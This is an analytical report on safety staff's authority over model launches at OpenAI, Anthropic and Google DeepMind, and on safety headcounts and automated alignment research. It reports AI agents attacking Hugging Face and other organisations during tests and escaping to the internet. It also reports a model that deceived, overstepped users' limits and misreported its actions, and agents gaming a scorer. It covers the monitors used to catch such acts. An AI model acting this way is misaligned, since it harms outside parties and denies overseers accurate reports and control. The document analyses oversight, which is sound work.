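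Mia Glaese's job, as OpenAI described it in July 2026, fits the Code's description of an executive who manages risk, but not the monitoring role, because she is also responsible for research. The same applies to Jared Kaplan at Anthropic if he still has both the titles he held in October 2024. Neither company is necessarily breaking its commitments, since each could give the monitoring role to another executive or argue that a different arrangement suits its structure.

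The Code also requires companies to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. This would have been relevant to the Superalignment team, whose leaders were senior but reportedly didn't get the computing power they were promised. Another commitment, on risk culture, includes giving staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives. The Code doesn't specify how to measure either, so a regulator would have to look at a company's organisation chart and at how it sets its safety staff's deadlines, budgets and promotions.

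## Can safety staff stop or delay a launch?

Safety staff at frontier developers can usually recommend that the company delay a model, but someone more senior makes the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a launch against the advice of the company's safety committee. When management agrees with what safety staff find, companies sometimes hold a model back because of it, as OpenAI did with GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026.

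### Advice, vetoes and control over resources

Someone with advisory authority can recommend a decision but not make it. A preparedness researcher who reports that a model could help build a biological weapon has this authority, as does a committee that reads the report and suggests a delay. Managers may find it awkward to ignore written advice, particularly if it could later become public, but they are free to do so.

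A veto lets its holder block a decision unless a named higher body overrules them. If a head of safety vetoed a launch, a chief executive who still wanted to go ahead would have to persuade the board. Without a veto, the head of safety would have to ask the board to stop the launch, probably at some risk to their career.

Control over resources means deciding how the company uses its staff, time and computing power. An executive who sets a launch date three weeks away has largely decided how much testing the model will get, whatever the safety framework requires. A safety engineer who can shut down a training run also has this kind of control over a model, even with no say in its release.

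### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designates ("OpenAI Leadership") makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and so can't hold up a launch by repeatedly asking for more tests.

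Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also means a member who often recommends delays could lose their seat within a year without being dismissed. The framework does not name the members.

The group does have some powers of its own. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear, and can ask for deeper testing or an outside expert's opinion. However, OpenAI expects it to try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

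At OpenAI, only the board can overrule leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Sam Altman was a member of the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but he had left it by that September. That month, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Peters's *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, the committee has the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Delaware's attorney general confirmed in October 2025, as part of her review of OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee could halt a release.

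At OpenAI, the power to veto a launch belongs to directors, not safety staff. It is unclear whether they have ever used it. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI's rules make it harder for management to hide unwelcome advice. The company promises to document the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. But leadership may reject the group's advice, so launching against it would not by itself be a breach.

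The Safety Advisory Group's role may have changed since 2025. Under the framework, the group receives a report on every covered model, but OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that staff's judgements "may be reviewed" with the group. That could be loose wording, or the group could now be seeing fewer models.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has come closer to having a veto. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to keeping the post. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the officer jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

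On a plain reading, the chief executive could not approve a launch without the officer's agreement, although the policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was much harder to ignore than an ordinary safety employee because he was a co-founder, but he was also responsible for research.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provision for outside review. The AI Safety Levels, the graded sets of precautions on which the old policy was based, are now covered in an appendix. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

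The argument for this change is that if one developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But the change weakens the position of safety staff even if the officer's powers are the same as before. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a rule that required a pause. Now they may have to argue about how far ahead the company is, which executives know more about. The policy is also changing quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after the rewrite.

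At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum must approve a model before release, and products built on the models go through separate reviews, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). For some dangerous capabilities, the company's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. According to a paraphrase in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, general release can go ahead only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves the safety case.

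Two councils have a broader role. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research and projects, as a longstanding internal review group. The AGI Futures Council includes senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Whether required approval is a stronger check than OpenAI's system of advice depends on who gives the approval. It is unclear how many safety staff sit on the Launch Review forum and whether a senior executive can overrule it. Google added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, called the section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

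A rule that applies only at general release may also take effect too late. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model, but did not publish its model card, a short safety and performance report, until about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model's safety, but people were using the model before outsiders could read about the tests.

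| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| **Anthropic** | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board | May 2025; rewritten February 2026 |
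| **Google DeepMind** | Staff who prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | Unclear | 2026 |

The wording of these documents has begun to matter legally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A safety employee can therefore warn that skipping a promised test might be illegal. But each company writes its own framework, and if the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, the company complies by letting the chief executive decide.

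### Following one result through OpenAI's procedure

In August 2026, testing produced evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Staff probably have more influence when they write the Capabilities Report than at any later stage, because senior people are unlikely to rerun the tests. For example, a specialist might explain that the model failed some tasks only because a tool crashed, so the score understates its ability.

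The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. In urgent cases, it can use a fast track, in which its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, so the company may have used the fast track.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. That wording mattered because the framework's rule about halting development applies to a model that is Critical, and there is no equivalent rule for one that might be. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, a narrower step than halting all development.

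Once the group has the Safeguards Report, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. It began releasing the model two days later with the most dangerous cyber uses blocked.

The bad result changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release. Similarly, on 5 November OpenAI released another model it rated Critical, GPT‑6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model is built to find and exploit security flaws. Limiting access this way is a sensible use of a dangerous but useful model if the vetting works. In tests, GPT‑6 Cyber helped OpenAI's researchers find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's developer,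 Mozilla, has begun releasing fixes.

If one of OpenAI's cyber specialists had thought Astra's safeguards were too weak, they could have recorded their doubts in the Safeguards Report and tried to convince the advisory group. If the group had agreed but leadership had not, Astra would still have gone ahead unless the board intervened. It is unclear what the group actually recommended, or whether any of its members disagreed.

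In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing the new version in mid-August 2026. OpenAI appears to have launched Astra before publishing that version. Staff were then applying the threshold before OpenAI had published the detailed safeguards for it.

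### Rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

The launch of GPT‑4o in May 2024 shows how a deadline can weaken safety staff even if nobody overrules them. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and invited employees to a celebration before the tests for catastrophic risks began. Staff then had about a week to complete the tests. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". Outside experts had spent longer red-teaming versions of the model, but that work was separate from the tests for catastrophic risks.

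An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post anonymously that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the schedule had been squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that some safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that GPT‑4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI had rated persuasion as borderline medium in the system card it published that August, and its rules allowed it to release a model with a medium score. More time might therefore have improved the assessment without changing the decision to release the model.

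In this case the staff identified the schedule as the problem, and leadership decided to keep to it. The staff had no formal way to insist on another week. They could ask their managers or try to reach the board, but the Safety and Security Committee did not exist until two weeks after the launch.

The Financial Times reported similar pressure in April 2025. Some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week before its planned release, whereas testers had six months for GPT‑4. One GPT‑4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for questions that a computer can mark, but automation can't do much to shorten a trial in which people spend days trying to plan an attack.

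These accounts come largely from anonymous staff and outside testers, who may have been more critical than their colleagues. But OpenAI's critics and defenders agree that the GPT‑4o tests had to fit the launch date. Even if safety staff could have vetoed the launch, rushed tests might have missed the risks that would justify a veto.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Safety staff could hardly have asked management to stop the test in time, since nobody at the company knew it had gone wrong.

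OpenAI then accepted substantial delays. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks. It also put its largest planned frontier training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, and resumed it on 28 August.

It is unclear who at OpenAI made these decisions or whether safety staff had asked for longer pauses. Such a public attack probably made it much easier for safety staff to get a pause in August than it would have been in June, with the same formal powers.

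OpenAI's monitoring worked better on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported.

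The people who respond to these alerts have more direct power than the Safety Advisory Group, because under OpenAI's 30-minute rule they should pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. A responder who is unsure in an emergency can therefore stop the work first and explain afterwards, whereas someone who is unsure about a launch has to convince leadership to wait.

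OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the activity recorded in July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew about the July attack when they built the system, and a future model might escape in a way that looks different.

A responder's power covers only one run or one group of agents, and only while the alarm lasts. The 11-day stop to all training of the strongest models was a decision about the company's schedule and spending, so leadership probably made it.

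### The cancelled release of GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, planned for October. Researchers had found problems in internal tests. Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessor in some ways, such as being less likely to give up on hard tasks, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within users' limits and accurately reporting what it had done, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026).

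Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model also tried to use external tools when doing so could be unsafe. These faults matter more in a model that works for hours without supervision than in one that only answers questions. For example, if a user asks the model to tidy a database and it deletes records without permission, an inaccurate final report could hide the damage.

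The decision hurt OpenAI's business. The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and the news came out the day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI could have found a less damaging way to appear careful, which suggests that appearances were not its only motive.

This is the clearest known case of safety tests stopping an OpenAI launch, but it doesn't show that safety staff can force the company to stop one. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear who made it. No published account describes a disagreement between her and the company's leaders. OpenAI had also spent the summer dealing with escaped models and could still sell the existing Astra, so its leaders had other good reasons to accept her team's findings.

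The framework only partly explains the decision. It doesn't track deception or exceeding instructions as capabilities with their own thresholds, but they count if a model is already High or Critical in a tracked area, because staff must then show that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. OpenAI may have applied that rule or a separate standard for alignment. Jain called the standard for releases "extremely high", but outsiders can't tell how close the model came to meeting it or what a later version would have to score.

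Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. One difficulty is that OpenAI currently has the best evidence about its own models, and a government regulator would need time and expert staff to catch up. But Jackson is right that the public is relying on the company's discretion, since OpenAI's leaders could also have approved the launch despite the two poor results.

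### Anthropic's pauses in the same summer

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted cyber evaluations run by outside organisations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. Halting the evaluations had a drawback for safety as well as for the business, because outside evaluators help a company learn what its models can do.

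Anthropic reported these incidents itself, but at least one had happened more than three months earlier, so its staff had either missed it or not made it public. It is unclear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered the pauses or whether any executive resisted them. As with OpenAI, the pauses followed real break-ins, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if, a week before a launch, Anthropic's safety staff predicted a danger that nobody had yet seen.

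### Drug makers and banks

Drug manufacturers must give some staff the power to reject a product, which AI safety staff lack. A US regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, and reviews production records to make sure any errors were fully investigated.

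If the quality unit rejects a batch of tablets because the records are incomplete, the head of the factory can't accept the risk and ship the batch anyway. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally considered adulterated, so selling it is illegal even if the tablets turn out to be harmless. Formal power doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. Food and Drug Administration inspectors regularly cite companies whose quality units fail to follow their own procedures.

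The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A quality unit checks each batch against a specification the company agreed before production, such as the amount of active ingredient in each tablet. Nobody has an equivalent specification for a safe AI model, and competent specialists can disagree about whether a test result is alarming. Rejecting one batch also costs much less than abandoning a model that took months to train. And tablets can't do harm until they leave the factory, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing.

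AI companies could still copy a narrower version of the power, such as letting a head of Preparedness block a launch because the required tests were unfinished, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. People can usually agree on whether a test is finished. This would have helped in 2024, when the dispute about GPT‑4o was mainly about time.

Banks offer better evidence about whether powerful risk staff make a difference. US rules require large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. They don't give that officer a general veto, but a bank may let its risk staff refuse a loan or limit how much a trading desk can lose.

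Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, gave more than 70 large US bank holding companies a yearly score for the strength of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

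Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far their shares fell on their worst days of the year. Across the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

This doesn't prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer. Cautious directors may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, so their caution could explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this, but risk officers weren't assigned to banks at random. The study also measures risk officers' status, pay and board attention rather than their formal power to veto decisions. Its findings suggest that an AI company would benefit from a well-paid head of safety who meets the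 directors often, even if that person couldn't block a launch.

The study would be hard to repeat with AI companies because only a handful develop frontier models, and none has yet had a disaster comparable to the financial crisis. Banks can express most of their risks in money and check their estimates against decades of losses. An AI risk officer who warns of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe has no such record, so a chief executive can more easily dismiss the estimate.

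### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on how companies should oversee their most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
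- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord probably helps safety staff most by giving them a route to the board, since the people who run the controls report to the committee. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the accord adds less there than at a company without one. The internal checking team resembles the internal auditors that Schuett proposed.

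None of the four layers includes an explicit right to stop a launch. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problems the committee hears about, but the company could release a model first and fix them later. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree the scope of the work, although the signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

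The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. For now, a safety employee whose company ignores the accord can remind managers of their promise but can't turn to a regulator to enforce it.

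## How many people do this work, and what determines demand for them?

The main public estimate is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 safety staff between them in early 2026, about 3.4% of their combined workforce. Three of the four companies say this is too low, but none has published its own figure. Demand for safety staff rises when models become more dangerous, products reach more people, something goes wrong or a law creates new duties. It falls when companies cut costs or give the work to AI.

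### The available counts

In a Bloomberg column of 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) argued that investment in safety jobs looked negligible compared with spending on more powerful models. The companies had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

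Olson explained the counting method in the column, which Mint reprinted in full as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, although Mentat described the method as undisclosed. Glass.ai looked for people who align models with human values, keep models secure or protect users' mental health. The count included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report flaws through bug-bounty programmes. Olson gave no breakdown by type of job.

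The method could undercount or overcount. It may miss an engineer who builds sandboxes but calls herself a software engineer on LinkedIn, and it may include a bug-bounty participant who spent one weekend on the company's products. Glass.ai put Anthropic's safety staff at 119. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. That is plausible, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and many of its goals need people from several departments. But Anthropic chose not to provide a better number, although it has the staff records to produce one.

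Mentat calculated the percentage. The column gives a workforce of "more than 11,000", and 373 is about 3.4% of 11,000. The true share would be slightly below 3.4% if the workforce was larger.

An average for four companies can also hide big differences between them. Mentat reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but it gives no source for these numbers, and they aren't in Olson's column. If they came from the same count as Anthropic's 119, the average would imply about 50 at Google DeepMind.

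Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers the whole field, including charities, universities and government bodies. He counted about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. His 2022 estimate was 400.

McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He put technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. Including another 20 governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the four companies account for only about a tenth of his total. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff, more than any of these companies.

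McAleese's company figures are low partly because he counted people who do safety research full-time, which excludes trust-and-safety analysts who ban accounts. Readers of his post were surprised by the numbers, and one thought that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that his estimates for past years kept rising as he found more organisations, and calculated that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field. Better counting therefore explains part of the apparent growth since 2022.

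### How the definition changes the share

The table uses 11,000 as the four companies' combined workforce, so every 110 people added to the count raise the share by one percentage point. The last two rows are illustrations.

| Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers only, from McAleese's 2025 figures for three of the companies | 85 | 11,000 | 0.8% |
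| Glass.ai's count | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Glass.ai's count plus 150 Anthropic engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 | 523 | 11,000 | 4.8% |
| Twice Glass.ai's count, if it missed half the safety staff | 746 | 11,000 | 6.8% |
| Glass.ai's count plus 1,000 contractors who review content | 1,373 | 12,000 | 11.4% |

Contractors have the largest effect and are the hardest to count. Outside firms employ them, so they may not appear on an AI company's website or list it as their employer on LinkedIn. Any count that includes them must add them to both the safety total and the workforce total. The figure of 1,000 is invented because the companies don't publish one, but a few large reviewing contracts could involve more people than all the safety researchers in Glass.ai's count.

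Security engineers are also hard to count. Glass.ai already included some of them, so adding a whole security department would count those people twice. Much of that department's work, such as protecting customer data, isn't specific to AI companies. It makes more sense to count only the engineers who contain models or protect their weights, but job titles often don't distinguish them from other security engineers.

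### What companies disclosed in late 2026

The figures reported so far from Anthropic's IPO filings cover its total workforce but not its safety staff. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over 12 months. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests at least 5,000 employees.

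If Anthropic still had only 119 safety staff, they would make up about 2.4% of a workforce that size. It has probably hired more. In July it was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

Safety staff could fall as a share of all employees even if safety teams weren't shrinking, because much of the growth is in sales. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety staff as a share of technical employees would be a fairer measure of a company's research priorities. The share of all employees is more relevant to trust and safety, since salespeople bring in customers whom trust-and-safety staff have to monitor.

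In September, Anthropic published a different measure of its effort. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead gives 6 to 12% for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, and may have combined the two figures.

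The computing power used for safety work is a poor measure of how many people do it. A trial in which novices spend two days trying to plan an attack takes a lot of staff time but little computing, while one researcher can use thousands of chips to retrain a model. The computing figure also covers only one week. Still, if a company published it every quarter, it would be harder for the company to cut safety research unnoticed.

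### What raises demand

A more capable model can directly create jobs under a safety framework. In 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of precautions, because its models might help people cause serious harm. In a recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, its staff cited the same growing danger as the reason the company needed more machine-learning specialists. Each new threshold requires classifiers and people to maintain them for as long as the model is on sale.

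New products and customers especially add to trust-and-safety work. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its revenue for the first nine months. Some of this probably came from other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers, rather than from people planning violence. But the estimate suggests that enforcement analysts have far more work than they can finish. Hiring more of them could therefore cost Anthropic revenue as well as salaries.

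Incidents can change a company's priorities much faster than it can recruit. Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff, however, began before its models' break-ins became public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team started a company-wide effort in early April because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which was more people than Glass.ai had counted on Anthropic's entire safety staff a month earlier. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

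The transfer was temporary, but each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer. Moving employees is faster than hiring, and these engineers already knew the systems they were securing. But a product engineer can't necessarily design a virology trial, so such transfers help security more than preparedness. They also wouldn't show up in job advertisements, so counting advertisements gives an incomplete picture of demand.

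The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July created longer-lasting work. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest models as agents, and asked outside testers to adopt new security practices. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts requires trained people on duty at all hours.

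Training can create more safety work than a company expects. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find reinforcement-learning exercises that reward a model for cheating, but a person had to review each exercise the monitors flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing exercises faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and its staff found problems in more than 10% of the exercises then in use. Some of the people who owned the exercises spent the freeze fixing them, so they were doing safety work although their job titles hadn't changed.

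Laws create steadier demand because a company can't drop the work when an incident fades from the news. To comply with the EU's Code of Practice or California's frontier AI law, a company needs staff who can run tests and keep records good enough to show a regulator. Yearly audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, would make much of this work recur, since employees have to gather the evidence and fix what the auditor finds.

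Much of the extra demand may come from outside the AI companies. Audits create work for auditors, and a public register like California's makes it easier for companies to find them. The few people who can judge a biological-weapons test could then work for a developer, an auditor or the regulator. A company can also meet many legal duties by giving existing staff more responsibilities, so a new law doesn't necessarily mean a bigger safety team.

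### What lowers demand

Cost-cutting has most visibly affected staff who review products, as in Meta's October 2025 job cuts. These reviewers are vulnerable because when a review prevents a scandal, managers see only the delay it caused. Reorganisations, such as OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness team, are weaker evidence of falling demand than job cuts, because they can move responsibilities without removing jobs.

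AI gives managers another way to limit hiring. Rai reports that in April 2026 the monthly value of Anthropic's own use of Claude overtook its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic valued that use at the prices it charges customers, so its actual cost was probably lower. The company also said in its filing that Claude is increasingly automating evaluations and safety audits, both central to preparedness and red-team work.

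*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. About a third of the machine-learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI, but technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. The study covers Anthropic as a whole, so safety teams may be different.

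Automation may affect safety jobs differently because agents also produce work that people have to check. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to track the agents. In most departments, watching what AI agents do is a side effect of using them, but it is already a large part of safety work. Automation could therefore mean that fewer people write tests and more people oversee the agents that write them.

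### Can AI agents do alignment research?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether AI agents could retrain small open models to behave better on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the problems included deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

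For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, but they couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

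The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if a model behaved well 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests, and a method that brought no improvement on one of them got a combined score of zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

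The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study team carried out and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

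Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try something, look at the score and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was probably partly luck. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

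An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The total costs are closer, because five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, before paying for the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the agents can test many methods for roughly what it costs to get one idea from a human researcher.

The study's comparison of human and agent starting ideas may matter more for jobs. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. For problems with good tests, then, an experienced researcher's suggestion of where to start may add little. Chen and colleagues still expect people to choose or build the tests and to refine the methods that agents find.

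They also tried something closer to a company's real work by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the agent was working to raise that score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems. A company also needs to find problems that nobody has written a test for yet.

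A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

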